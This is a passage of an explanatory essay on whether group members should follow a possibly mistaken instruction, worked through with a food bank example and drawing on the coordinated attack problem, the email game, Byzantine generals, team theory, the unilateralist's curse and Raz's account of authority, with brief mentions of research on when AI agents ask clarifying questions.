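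Answers about the goal, such as what the agent should produce, lost most of their value between 10% and 30% of the way through the task, and nearly all of it by halfway. Gulati and colleagues conclude that answers about inputs, such as where the data are, stay useful until about 50%, though by then the gain had fallen from 0.13 at the 10% mark to only 0.03.

The pattern was weaker elsewhere. On TheAgentCompany, a set of simulated office tasks, the timing of goal answers made no reliable difference, perhaps because the agents usually failed even with full instructions. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repairs, a goal answer at 90% still raised success from 0.46 to 0.71. So a late answer about the goal can still help, and how quickly it loses value depends on how much of its earlier work the agent can keep.

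In another 300 sessions, the researchers let three models ask questions and warned them that critical information might be missing. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

Ana's question is about the goal. If the organiser rings back when she has unloaded half the van, she can at least reload it, but Ben also has to hear the news and carry the tables out.

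### Why Ana can't simply pass on her doubt

If the organiser can't answer, Ana could warn Ben herself. Computer scientists have used the *coordinated attack problem*, a puzzle Jim Gray introduced in 1978, to study what happens when such warnings may not arrive. Two generals are camped on hills on either side of a valley, and the enemy is in the valley. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone is defeated. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* explains that, because the generals want the same outcome, their only opponent is the environment that controls the messages.

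General A sends a messenger to General B proposing an attack at dawn. The messenger gets through, but A doesn't know that and won't attack without being sure that B will too. So B sends back an acknowledgement, but doesn't know whether it arrived. If it didn't, A will stay in camp, so B can't safely attack either. A can acknowledge the acknowledgement, but then A doesn't know whether that message got through.

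Sending more messages doesn't help. Suppose the attack became safe after some minimum number of messages were delivered. The general who sent the last one couldn't tell whether it had arrived. If it hadn't, too few messages would have got through to make the attack safe. That general therefore wouldn't attack, so that number wasn't enough.

Halpern and Moses (1990) proved in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* that when generals following a correct plan attack, it must be common knowledge that they are attacking. They also proved that messages that might fail can't create common knowledge. Therefore, as *Common knowledge revisited* explains, neither general ever attacks under any correct plan.

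"Correct" here rules out even a tiny risk that one general attacks alone, but Ana might accept a small one. In *The Electronic Mail Game*, Rubinstein (1989) replaced certainty with probabilities and payoffs, and found that coordination could still fail.

Ana and Ben can play his game, although the payoffs differ from those in the food bank example. The hall is the right building on nine evenings in ten, and the school is right on the tenth. Only Ana learns which is right. They get 10 each if they meet at the right building and 0 if they meet at the wrong one. If they go to different buildings, the one at the school loses 20 and the one at the hall gets 0. When the school is right, Ana's phone automatically sends Ben a message, and each phone then confirms every message it receives, including confirmations. Each message has a 10% chance of failing, and the exchange ends at the first failure.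 Ana and Ben each see only how many messages their own phone has sent.

Suppose Ana goes to the hall on ordinary evenings, and follow what happens as the number of messages grows:

1. Ben has received nothing. Either this is an ordinary evening (probability 0.9) or the first message failed (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). He is almost sure that it is an ordinary evening, so he goes to the hall.
2. Ana knows that the school is right and has sent one message, but has had no confirmation. Either her message failed (0.1) or it arrived and Ben's reply failed (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). The chance that he received nothing is 0.1/0.19, or about 53%, and in that case he is at the hall. Going to the school is worth at most 0.47 × 10 − 0.53 × 20, or about −5.8. She goes to the hall.
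3. Ben has received one message and his phone has replied, but nothing more has come. The chance that his reply failed is again 53%, and then Ana is in the position described in step 2 and goes to the hall. He goes there too.

The same argument applies to every later message. Even if fifty messages get through, both still go to the hall, although each knows that the school is right and that the other knows it. *Faulty Communication* extends the result to larger groups whose members hold public meetings but never all meet together.

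The confirmations cause the trouble in this game. Suppose Ana's phone sends one message and Ben's phone doesn't reply. If Ben goes to the school whenever he gets the message, Ana's expected payoff from going there is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, so she goes. They coordinate on nine of every ten evenings when the school is the right place. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) describes a variation in which a mediator informs both players in the same way. They can again coordinate on the riskier and more rewarding action if messages fail rarely enough.

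Rubinstein's result also depends on a heavy penalty for the person who switches alone. In the mild version of the food bank, a split is worth 0. If Ana were certain that the hall was wrong and had received no confirmation, the school would be worth about 4.7 and the hall about 2.1, so she would go to the school and the chain would break at step 2. With a single message that had a 10% chance of failing, going to the school would be worth 9, compared with 4 for joining Ben in the wrong building.

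In theory, a warning can therefore be good enough, but people may overestimate how good theirs is. Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2025), in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, ran a game with 802 people in which two colleagues arrive at work ten minutes apart. Each knows only their own arrival time. If both arrive before 9:00, they do best by meeting in the canteen. The penalty is slightly larger if both go to their offices, and it can be hundreds of times larger if they make different choices. Someone who arrives at 8:50 may have a colleague who arrives at 9:00 and must go to the office, so the office is the careful choice. But then someone who arrives at 8:40 has to worry about a colleague who arrives at 8:50, and so on back to the earliest arrival. The only plan that never causes a mismatch is for both to go to the office every time.

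That plan would have left each online player with $9.80 of an initial $10 after ten rounds. Players kept $2.36 on average, and only 14% of pairs finished all ten rounds with money left. Most players went to the canteen when they arrived at 8:40 or earlier, and those who arrived by 8:30 were very confident that their colleague would do the same. These choices don't necessarily show poor reasoning, because a player who understands the argument is still right to go to the canteen at 8:20 if they expect their colleague to act like most players.

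### Why strong private evidence may change nothing

Larger groups have a further problem if members can't share what they have seen. In *Social Learning with Coordination Motives*, Song (2015) analysed a series of groups that each choose between two actions, one of which is right. Members gain from choosing the right action and from matching others in their group. Each group can see what an earlier group did.

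If the members of a group share their evidence, their wish to act alike can help later groups. They can all switch together when the evidence is strong, and anyone who sees the switch learns from it. But Song also considered groups in which each member has private evidence, can't share it, and sees only what the previous group did. If these groups are large enough, the probability of choosing correctly never approaches 1, however long the series goes on. With some probability, the groups settle on the wrong action and stay there, even when a member's private evidence can be arbitrarily strong.

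For example, suppose there are fifty other volunteers, and Ana gets 10 points for being at the right building plus 1 for each volunteer who is there with her. Everyone knows that last week's group went to the hall. Ana has now seen a notice that makes her almost certain the hall is wrong, but the others probably haven't seen it, so she expects them to go to the hall. Going there would get her 50 points, while going to the school would get her 10. If ten others have seen the same notice, each of them makes the same calculation. Someone watching them all walk into the hall can't tell that eleven of them were almost certain it was the wrong building.

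Song's groups follow what others did before them, not an instruction, but an instruction that everyone has received could have the same effect. Such a group has what Halpern and Moses call *distributed knowledge* that the signal is wrong. Someone who knew everything the members know would know this, even though no member may be able to use that knowledge.

### When the members can compare notes

Now suppose the organiser is on a plane but Ana can ring Ben. On a call, each can hear that the other has heard, so they don't need the endless confirmations. At 53%, the hall is still slightly more likely to be right than the school, so Ana has no good alternative to announce and needs to find out what Ben has seen.

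If Ben has had no warning, the chance that the hall is right rises to 84%, and they should both go there. If he has had an independent warning, it falls to 12%, and they should both go to the school. Before Ana rings, the call raises the expected value of the evening to 9.12 in the mild version and 5.59 in the harmful one. These are gains of 1.94 and 5.59 respectively, compared with 2.82 and 10 for an answer from the organiser that reached them both.

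Those figures depend on the warnings being independent. If Ana and Ben both saw the same lorry, the second report adds no information and the probability should stay at 53%. Treating it as a second warning would send them to the school, which in the harmful version is worth −5.9, while agreeing to stay at home is worth 0. So Ana should ask Ben what he saw, where and when, before asking what he thinks.

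The call may also reveal that Ben's text says "school". Perhaps the organiser sent two different texts, or perhaps Ben is misreporting his. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease studied this kind of situation in 1982 as the *Byzantine generals problem*. A commanding general sends an order to several lieutenants, who can then exchange messages. Here, unlike in the coordinated attack problem, every message arrives, but some of the generals, possibly including the commander, may be traitors who send false ones. A solution has to meet two conditions:

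- All loyal lieutenants follow the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant follows the order that the commander sent.

With unsigned messages, this is possible only if more than two-thirds of the generals, counting the commander, are loyal. Three generals, for example, can't cope with one traitor. Suppose the commander tells a lieutenant to attack, but the other lieutenant reports that the order was to retreat. If the other lieutenant is the traitor, the second condition requires the first to attack. But the first lieutenant would receive the same messages if the commander were the traitor and had sent different orders, so he has to attack in that case too. By the same reasoning, the other lieutenant has to retreat, so the two loyal lieutenants act differently.

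A fourth general solves the problem. Each lieutenant tells the other two what the commander said, then follows the majority of the three versions. If the commander is loyal, each loyal lieutenant has at least two true copies of the order. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and have the same three versions, so they make the same choice. Signatures that nobody can forge remove the limit, because a lieutenant who holds two conflicting signed orders can show them to the others as proof that the commander is a traitor.

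Such a procedure would help the volunteers if a prankster or a faulty network had given them different texts. It would not help with the lorry, because the second condition requires loyal lieutenants to follow a loyal commander's order whether or not the order is good. If an honest organiser tells everyone to go to a hall with an unsafe ceiling, everyone in a group that meets both conditions will go there. To find out whether the order is right, the members need evidence about the hall, and the number of them who received the same text doesn't provide any.

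### Short of following or deviating

Even if Ana can't reach anyone, she may not have to choose between the buildings immediately. She could wait, look for evidence of what the organiser meant, start with steps she can undo, or stop altogether. The value of each option depends on what Ben does in the meantime.

If Ana waits, the organiser's silence is evidence that the plan still holds only if the organiser could have corrected a mistake. Suppose there were an even chance that the organiser would have corrected a mistake by now. Hearing no correction would then raise the probability that the hall is right from 53% to 69%, just above the two-thirds that Ana needs in the harmful version, so she would go. But an organiser on a plane would be silent whether the hall was right or wrong, so the probability stays at 53%. If Ana takes the silence as confirmation and goes, she has a 47% chance of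 helping to bring a crowd under an unsafe ceiling.

Waiting for an answer is worth nothing if there is no chance of one. If there is a one-in-four chance that the organiser will reply to both of them within the next half hour, the wait is worth about 0.7 in the mild version and 2.5 in the harmful one, before subtracting the loss from opening late. Meanwhile Ben is at the hall and Ana isn't, so they have already split, and the split may become permanent if he gives up and goes home. They can avoid this by agreeing beforehand on how long to wait and where to go afterwards, much as aviation's lost-radio rules let controllers predict what a silent aircraft will do.

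Ana could also search for evidence of what the organiser meant, such as by scrolling back through the group chat or checking the posters for tonight's stall. The model by Wang and colleagues suggests that she should search longer when the organiser is harder to reach. But in that model, whatever an agent finds is correct and only that agent needs it. Ana might find a poster that is out of date. And if she finds proof in a private email that the organiser meant the school, acting on it alone causes a split, just as acting on a private answer would. A message in the group chat is more useful because Ben can find it too and Ana can guess that he might look there, though she can't be sure that he has.

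Doing the reversible steps first keeps more options open. Gulati and colleagues reason that the more the work so far depended on the missing information, the less a late answer can help. On TheAgentCompany, the first steps were often steps that any version of the task would need, such as opening a browser, and none of the work done before the 10% mark was wasted. On MCP-Atlas, about 38% of the work done before that mark was wasted. Ana can likewise load the van and drive to the junction where the roads to the hall and the school divide.

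A step that Ana can undo causes trouble when it leads Ben to take one that he can't. If she parks outside the hall with the van still loaded, she may think she can still change her mind. Ben sees the van, concludes that the plan is going ahead and lets the queue in. A reversible step can also leave them acting on different plans if it delays her, for example if Ben needs the food by six and she is still at the junction.

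If Ana stops altogether, she can prevent a joint error only because the stall can't open without her. In the harmful version, stopping is therefore worth 0 if Ben follows, the same as going to the school. In the mild version, stopping gives up the 7.18 she could expect from following. If any nine of ten volunteers could open the stall and Ana stopped quietly, the other nine would still go to the hall, and she would have split from the group without preventing the harm. An AI agent on a shared job has the same problem if the other agents can finish without it, even if it halts exactly when it should. In such cases, a member who stops can protect the group only if the others notice before they act and understand it as a reason to stop too.

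## What should a member assume about the others' doubts?

So far, we have assumed that Ben goes to the hall whatever he sees on the way. But he may have doubts of his own and go to the school instead. Let q be the probability that he follows the signal, and suppose for now that q does not depend on whether the signal is right.

In the mild version, if Ana goes to the hall, she meets Ben with probability q, and a stall there is worth 10p + 4(1 − p), or 4 + 6p. If she goes to the school, she meets him with probability 1 − q, and a stall there is worth 10 − 6p. Missing him is worth 0 either way. Following is at least as good when q(4 + 6p) ≥ (1 − q)(10 − 6p), which simplifies to

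q ≥ (10 − 6p) / 14.

If strong evidence has lowered p to 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.63, so Ana should go to the hall, even though it is probably wrong, as long as Ben is at least 63% likely to be there. If p is 0.53, as it is after she sees the lorry, Ben needs to be only 49% likely to be there. Even if she is certain the hall is wrong, she should go if Ben is at least 71% likely to be there.

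In the harmful version, the same steps give q ≤ 3p − 1, so Ana should follow only if Ben is sufficiently unlikely to. When p is 53%, a stall at the hall is worth −4.1 on average and a stall at the school −5.9, so she would rather not meet him. She should go to the hall if his chance of following is below 59% and to the school if it is above. If she can stay at home, she gets 0 for certain and doesn't have to guess what he will do. Whatever Ben does, she should follow if p is above 2/3 and go to the school if it is below 1/3.

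### What Ana can infer about Ben

Ben's choice probably does depend on whether the signal is right, because he may have seen a warning too. On an average evening he gets one with probability 17%. Ana's own warning makes it more likely that the hall is wrong, and therefore more likely that he got one:

(9/17 × 0.1) + (8/17 × 0.8) = 7.3/17, or about 43%.

So even after seeing the lorry, Ana should think that Ben has probably seen nothing unusual. She could easily overestimate the chance that he has, just as participants in the study by Marti and colleagues overestimated how many people shared their answers. If Ben has seen nothing, he thinks there is only a 12% chance that Ana has seen something, and he is driving to the hall expecting to find her there.

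Suppose Ana knows that Ben goes to the school whenever he gets a warning. If she gets a warning herself, she should put q at 57%. If she forgot that her warning is evidence that he got one too, she would put q at 83%. In the mild version, both figures are above 49%, so she goes to the hall either way. In the harmful version, the error would change her decision, because 83% is above the 59% limit and 57% is just below it.

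With the correct figure, going to the hall is worth 2.88 in the harmful version and going to the school is worth 2.71. Both are now positive because Ben tends to be at the hall when it is safe and at the school when it isn't, so meeting him at either place is a good sign. This adds the same amount to both options, so the limits on q still hold.

### Three policies for the pair

A *policy* is a rule, fixed in advance, for what a member does given each piece of evidence she might receive. Ana and Ben can't talk tonight, but they could have agreed on a policy when they joined the food bank. They might both always follow the organiser's text, or each go to the school after a warning. Or they might choose one of them, say Ana, to go to the school after a warning, while Ben always goes to the hall.

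| | Both always follow | Both deviate after a warning | Only Ana deviates after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at the right place | 90% | 79.3% | 81% |
| Split | 0% | 19.4% | 17% |
| Both at the wrong place | 10% | 1.3% | 2% |
| Value, mild version | 9.40 | 7.98 | 8.18 |
| Value, harmful version | 7.00 | 7.67 | 7.70 |

If both deviate whenever they get a warning, they meet at the right place when the signal is right and neither gets a warning (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729), or when it is wrong and both get one (0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.064). They meet at the wrong place when the signal is right but both get false warnings (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009), or when it is wrong and both miss the mistake (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.004). The value is 0.793 × 10 + 0.013 × 4 = 7.98 in the mild version and 0.793 × 10 − 0.013 × 20 = 7.67 in the harmful one. If only Ana deviates when warned, they meet at the right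 place when the signal is right and she gets no warning (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81), and at the wrong place when it is wrong and she misses the mistake (0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02).

The ranking reverses because, when the signal is wrong, Ana's dissent loses points in the mild version but prevents a loss in the harmful one. In 100 evenings she gets 17 warnings. On nine of those evenings the signal is right, and her dissent loses 10 points each time. On the other eight, in the mild version, it loses the 4 points that a stall in the wrong building would have been worth. In the harmful version, it prevents a loss of 20 points on each of those eight evenings. She therefore saves 160 points and loses 90, a net gain of 0.70 points per evening.

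If Ana is already dissenting in the harmful version, should Ben do so too? Over a thousand evenings he gets 170 warnings:

- On 81 evenings, the signal is right and Ana has seen nothing. Ben ruins a good stall, for a total loss of 810.
- On 9, the signal is right but both get a false warning. They open a stall in the unsafe building instead of splitting, which loses 180.
- On 16, the signal is wrong and Ana has missed it. Ben prevents the harm, which saves 320.
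- On 64, the signal is wrong and both have noticed. They meet at the school instead of splitting, which gains 640.

The total is a loss of 30, or 0.03 per evening. Ana already catches four mistakes in five, so Ben has few left to catch, and he adds false alarms.

With the other numbers unchanged, a single dissenter is best only when the value of a joint error is between −11.25 and about −24. If the harm is smaller, both should always follow, and if it is greater, both should deviate after a warning. The value of both deviating also depends on the warnings being independent. If both volunteers always see the same lorry, or if the members are copies of one AI model that tend to notice the same things, the value of both deviating in the harmful version drops to 6.70, while one dissenter is still worth 7.70.

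### The best rule for a team

The economist Jacob Marschak founded team theory in the 1950s to study groups whose members share a goal but have different information, and developed it with Roy Radner in *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972). In the theory, the channels of communication are fixed, and the problem is to find the policy that makes the best use of them. A policy is *person-by-person optimal* if no member can improve the team's result by changing only her own part of it, and *team-optimal* if no change to any number of parts would improve the result.

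A policy can meet the weaker standard and still be poor. Suppose that in the mild version Ana and Ben both always go to the school, whatever the organiser writes, which is worth 4.60. If only one of them switches to the hall, they end up in different places. They would have to switch together to get 9.40.

In the mild version, always following meets both standards. In the harmful version, always following meets neither, because either volunteer could raise the value from 7.00 to 7.70 by becoming the dissenter. Having both deviate also fails, because either could gain 0.03 by stopping. A policy with one dissenter, either Ana or Ben, meets both standards. The policies not shown in the table, in which someone goes to the school without having seen anything wrong, all do worse.

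Radner showed in 1962 that the two standards coincide when the team's loss is a smooth, strictly convex function of the members' actions. The volunteers who share a goal and choose an arrival time have a loss of this kind, so they can't get stuck at a poor policy that no one can improve alone. Ana and Ben can get stuck because they are choosing between two buildings, with nothing in between.

Finding the best policy can also be hard. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* notes that Tsitsiklis and Athans proved the general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Ana and Ben each have four possible policies, so they have sixteen combinations to compare. Ten volunteers who could each receive any of ten pieces of evidence would have about 10³⁰ combinations.

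### "What should we do?"

Almost anyone would choose always going to the hall over always going to the school, but it is surprisingly hard to explain why Ana should. If Ana and Ben each ask "What should I do?", the answer is to go wherever the other goes. Both policies fit that answer, so it gives neither of them a reason to prefer the hall's 9.40 to the school's 4.60.

The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden proposed that people in such situations use *team reasoning*. Each member asks "What should we do?", works out which combination of policies is best for the group, and does her part. In the mild version, Ana concludes that they should both follow the text even after a warning, so she drives past the lorry to the hall.

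In the harmful version, a volunteer can work out by team reasoning that exactly one of them should dissent, but not which one. If they never agreed on this and each leaves it to the other, they get 7.00, which is 0.70 less than with one dissenter. If both dissent, they get 7.67, only 0.03 less. A volunteer who isn't sure whose job it is should therefore assume it is hers.

However, Ana can't assume that Ben reasons this way. He may never have thought of the two of them as a team, or he may trust what he sees. Sugden accepts that a member needs some assurance that the others will also do their part. Bacharach allowed for members who fail to reason as a team. In his account, those who do reason as a team choose the best policy given the chance that others won't. Ana therefore still has to estimate q, though she can use team reasoning to predict what Ben will do if he thinks as she does.

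In the mild version, the objection is weaker than it seems. Even if Ben acts on every warning he gets, Ana should still go to the hall after seeing the lorry, because going there is worth 5.14 to the team and going to the school is worth 3.98. She should abandon the joint plan only if she thinks Ben is even less inclined to follow it than this assumes.

### When anyone can stop the plan

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe a problem that arises when any one member of a group can act for all of them. In one of their examples, twenty countries can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide it would be a mistake, but one judges the benefits to be greater and goes ahead. Although all twenty may want what is best for the world, the country with the most favourable estimate decides for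 all of them, and that estimate is likely to be too high.

In their model, an initiative has a true value V, which is the same whoever carries it out. Each of N agents forms an estimate equal to V plus an independent random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, one agent correctly holds back from a harmful initiative with probability F(−V). The chance that at least one agent goes ahead is therefore

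1 − F(−V)ᴺ.

Suppose the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and V is −1. One agent acting alone would go ahead 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%, and it approaches 100% as the group grows. This happens even if no agent is selfish or biased.

The curse applies to Ana because she can stop the stall at the hall on her own, even though she can't open one at the school without Ben. When any member can spoil a joint plan, the most pessimistic one decides for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues count this as the same problem "with merely the sign reversed", and their examples include a committee that can't meet unless every member attends and the veto in the UN Security Council.

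Suppose the harmful version has ten volunteers, all of them indispensable, and each stays at home after a warning. When the hall is safe, the chance that at least one of them gets a false warning is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. This plan almost never harms anyone, but it is worth only 3.1, compared with 7.00 if all ten always follow and 7.70 if one named volunteer may stay at home. With two volunteers the curse is weak, and staying at home after a warning is worth 7.21, slightly better than always following, but with three or more it is worse than always following.

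Now suppose that any six of the ten can open the stall, so it stays shut only if at least five volunteers stay at home. Five false warnings are very unlikely, while a real mistake will usually produce about eight warnings. If everyone acts on their own warning, the plan is worth 8.97. Private doubts can therefore protect a plan that needs only a majority, even though they ruin one that needs everybody.

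### How much should Ana hold back?

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*. Someone who can act or spoil alone, and who cares about the common good, should do so less readily, so that the group no longer acts or spoils too often. They describe three ways to achieve this: members could discuss their evidence (which Ana and Ben can't do), adjust their own judgements to allow for the curse, or defer to a rule about who decides.

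Ana's choice matters only if Ben turns up, so she should consider only that case. If Ben stays at home after every warning, his turning up means that he had no warning, and the probability that the hall is right is 84%. That is above her threshold of two-thirds, so she should go. But Ben can reason in the same way and go despite his own warning. His turning up would then be no evidence about the hall, so the probability would fall back to 53% and Ana should stay at home.

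*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, works through this circle using Feddersen and Pesendorfer's analysis of jury voting. Each member can escape the circle by acting on her evidence only some of the time. In our example, each volunteer should stay at home after 59% of warnings, which gives a value of 7.41. This is better than both 7.21 and 7.00, but worse than naming one dissenter.

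The post argues that informal discussions exaggerate the curse, because it afflicts only agents who naively act on their own judgement. In its example, scientists can each publish a paper that is equally likely to be good or harmful. Suppose there are fifteen scientists, and each one's impression of the paper is right 75% of the time. If they all act naively, someone will publish a harmful paper about 99% of the time. If they are rational, a scientist who thinks the paper is good will publish it only about 15% of the time. By the post's formulas, someone will then publish a harmful paper 43% of the time, and a good paper will go unpublished 18% of the time. With a majority vote, each mistake would happen about 2% of the time. The post accepts that the original result is correct and that Bostrom and colleagues also discuss rational agents, though they doubted that people could do such calculations.

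Deferring to a rule is simpler. Bostrom and colleagues consider a rule that only the tallest person who could act gets to decide. This is the same arrangement as naming Ana as the dissenter, and it needs no communication on the night. They point out that it offers no protection if the tallest person has poor judgement, and that few groups would accept it.

They also suggest that members who can't hold a vote should imagine one and act accordingly. This works badly for the volunteers, because an imagined vote can't reveal evidence that members haven't shared. After a warning, Ana thinks the hall is probably right, in which case most of the ten have seen nothing and would vote to go ahead, so she goes. Every other volunteer with a warning reasons the same way. Nobody stays at home, even on evenings when eight of them have seen the builders, and the value falls back to 7.00.

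### Objections to conformity

Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that history may count against their principle. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought they should stay secret, so if he had imagined a vote among them, he would have kept quiet. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, bases its case against the principle on this historical record.

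Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of mavericks better than their failures, and that a wider electorate might have supported Ellsberg. They also argue that the curse may have done good in the past by offsetting excessive deference to authority. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas conclude that if people are still too deferential, removing the curse alone could make matters worse. This is a serious problem for the principle, because a member who already follows instructions too readily doesn't need another reason to do so, and she may not know whether she is too deferential.

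The 2013 version also contains an objection that the published paper doesn't discuss separately. Conformity makes groups better at working together, including groups that do harm. If any boss of a criminal cartel can destroy it by leaving, the rest of society is better off when each boss leaves as soon as he sees fit. The principle tells members how to serve a shared goal, so the case for it depends on whether that goal is worth serving.

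Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions often deal with the problem already. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later testing is meant to catch such dangers. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where nobody has built such safeguards, as with new technologies, poorly regulated activities and rare disasters. By the same reasoning, Ana can follow a doubtful text more readily if someone will inspect the ceiling before the crowd comes in.

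### When followers know too much

The more evidence members have of their own, the less sure each can be that the others will follow. Kyriazis and Lou (2023), in *It's Not Always the Leader's Fault*, show that this can undermine a signal even when it is correct. In their model, a leader knows how favourable the conditions are for a joint effort and makes an irreversible decision first. Her followers see her decision, and each also has a private estimate of the conditions. They then decide simultaneously whether to join in. All of them have the same goal.

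A player who joins the effort receives θ + A − 1, where θ measures how favorable the conditions are and A is the share of the other players who join. A player who doesn't join receives 0. Suppose there are two followers, θ is 0.3 and the leader has already joined. A follower who joins gets 0.3 if the other follower joins too, and loses 0.2 if not. He should join only if he thinks the other follower is at least 40% likely to join.

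If the followers' private estimates are vague enough, and everyone is rational and expects the others to be, the only possible outcome is that the leader acts when conditions are good and everyone follows. Each follower relies mainly on the leader's example and knows that the others do too. When their estimates are precise, her example adds little to what they know, and each has to worry about how the others have read the situation. They may then refuse to join even if it is common knowledge that joining would be best for everyone. A leader who foresees this may not act even though she knows that conditions are good.

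The result shows that coordination can fail when followers are well informed, but it doesn't show that it will. Kyriazis and Lou don't recommend keeping followers uninformed, since a leader may need to learn from them. In their main model, the leader is perfectly informed, so the followers' evidence can't correct her. Ana's organiser, however, is wrong on one evening in ten, so Ana's evidence can be worth having.

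### Following without evaluating

A group could avoid this uncertainty if its members didn't form their own views. The management theorist Herbert Simon described authority as a relationship in which a subordinate lets a superior's decision guide his behaviour without examining its merits himself. In the working paper *Simon Says?*, Rantakari (2018) asks when such an arrangement can last and when it is worth having.

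In the model, two subordinates repeatedly carry out related tasks, and the right action for each task depends on the conditions for both. They can gather information, share it and agree on a plan, or a superior can gather it at a higher cost and tell each of them what to do. The superior can't enforce anything by contract. The subordinates are free to investigate for themselves, but under authority they choose not to.

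Authority helps in this model because the subordinates' interests conflict. Subordinates who study the conditions also discover ways to benefit at each other's expense, while those who only receive an instruction learn what to do without discovering those opportunities. Authority works best when subordinates care moderately about the future. If they care a great deal, they can cooperate without the added cost of a superior, and if they care very little, the superior can no longer hide enough from them to justify that cost.

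Rantakari also quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow, who argued that sanctions can't explain most obedience: "An individual obeys authority because he expects that others will obey it." Ana's calculation with q leads to the same conclusion, at least in the mild version.

When neither choice can be wrong, people lose very little by following without thought. *Local Coordination and the Geometry of Social Networks* (Hutchcroft, Rospuskova and Tamuz, 2026) studies people in a large network who only want to match their neighbours and can communicate only over short distances. If any scheme allows nearly all neighbours to match, so does one in which people do what a local leader tells them.

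Ana and Ben have no conflict of interest, but their choice of building can be wrong, so they need to know whether it is worth looking for themselves. In the mild version, both volunteers ignore their warnings under the best policy, so neither should check the hall if doing so takes any effort. In the harmful version, Ana's checking is worth 0.70 per evening if she is the named dissenter, so she should take the road past the hall. Ben's checking is worth nothing, because under the best policy he goes to the hall whatever he sees, so he should follow the text without evaluating it.

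## Does a mistaken instruction still bind the people it addresses?

Ana can calculate whether going to the hall has a better expected result than staying away, but she might have a duty to go either way. She agreed to work under the organiser and Ben is counting on her, so she might wrong one of them by staying away.

People can also have good reason to follow an instruction without a duty to follow it. Suppose a surveyor with no connection to the food bank texts Ana and Ben every week to recommend a building, and she is right more often than the organiser. They would have good reason to take her advice, but she would have no right to complain if they ignored it.

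Agreeing to take on a role may affect whether a mistaken instruction binds someone. In *The Questions of Authority* (1992), the legal theorist Frederick Schauer points out that few citizens ever consented to their country's laws in any real sense, whereas most officials chose their jobs and many swore an oath. He asks whether officials therefore have a stronger duty than other people to obey the law, or a duty that other people don't have at all. Ana is more like an official than a citizen, since she volunteered.

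### Raz on why a wrong directive can bind

*The Morality of Freedom* (1986), by the philosopher Joseph Raz, gives an influential account of how a mistaken directive can bind people. Raz starts with two people who ask an arbitrator to settle a dispute. She should base her decision on the reasons that already apply to them, and they should then act on it without reopening the argument. If each obeyed only after checking that she was right, they would have gained nothing by going to her.

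Raz concludes that a directive from a legitimate authority replaces the reasons it was meant to reflect, which he calls the *pre-emption thesis*. Suppose the organiser chose the hall for its kitchen and parking. If Ana treats the organiser's text as a further reason to go there, on top of the kitchen and parking, she counts those reasons twice. The text also gives her what Raz calls an *exclusionary reason*, a reason not to act on certain other reasons. She may still think about the school's larger car park, but she shouldn't go to the school because of it.

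Not everyone who issues directives has this kind of authority. Under Raz's *normal justification thesis*, the usual way to show that one person has authority over another is to show that the other person would comply better with the reasons that already apply to her if she accepted the directives as binding than if she tried to act on those reasons directly.

Raz argues from error rates that someone in Ana's position should replace her own judgement with the organiser's, rather than just give the organiser's extra weight. Suppose an authority makes fewer mistakes than you do, and you can't otherwise tell which of you is right in a given case. If you only give its view extra weight, you will still sometimes overrule it, and in those cases you will make mistakes at your own, higher rate. You can match the authority's record only by deferring every time.

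In the food bank example, the organiser is wrong on 100 evenings in a thousand. If Ana works alone and goes to the school whenever she gets a warning, she is wrong on 110, because she gets 90 false warnings and misses 20 real mistakes. She should therefore defer to the organiser. But if she can get two independent warnings and overrules the organiser only when she gets both, she is wrong on 45 evenings, because two warnings together are stronger evidence that the organiser is mistaken.

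Raz can accept this because he thinks authority varies with the person and the subject. For example, a government may have authority over most people about the safety of drugs but not over an expert pharmacologist. Still, whether Ana should defer depends on which cases she groups together. Over all evenings, she does better by deferring than by acting on every warning, but on evenings with two warnings she does better by overruling. If she can divide the cases as finely as she likes, she ends up judging each evening separately, which accepting an authority was supposed to make unnecessary.

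### Clear mistakes and great ones

Raz also distinguishes how large a mistake is from how clear it is. In his example, someone adds up about thirty numbers, exactly one of which has a decimal fraction. A whole-number total is obviously wrong, even if it is off by less than one. But a total might be off by several thousand without anyone noticing until they redo the sum.

If people could disregard a directive whenever it was greatly mistaken, they would have to redo the authority's reasoning to find out whether it was, but they can spot a clear mistake without doing that. Raz took no position on whether clearly mistaken directives bind, but he argued that an authority could still do its job even if those directives didn't bind.

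Clear mistakes are also easier for a group to handle because the other members can usually see them too. If the hall burned down last week and the whole town knows, Ana can be fairly confident that Ben won't go there. An unsafe ceiling is a much worse problem than an inconvenient location, but Ana may be the only one with any reason to suspect it.

Raz also accepted that the parties might be right to challenge an arbitrator's decision if she was drunk or bribed, or if important new evidence turned up. The arrival of more builders after the organiser wrote the instruction is new evidence of this kind. But a challenge normally goes to somebody who can reopen the case. When nobody can ask, Ana has to decide by herself whether the evidence is important enough, and as far as Ben knows, the instruction still applies.

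### Raz's test when nobody can ask

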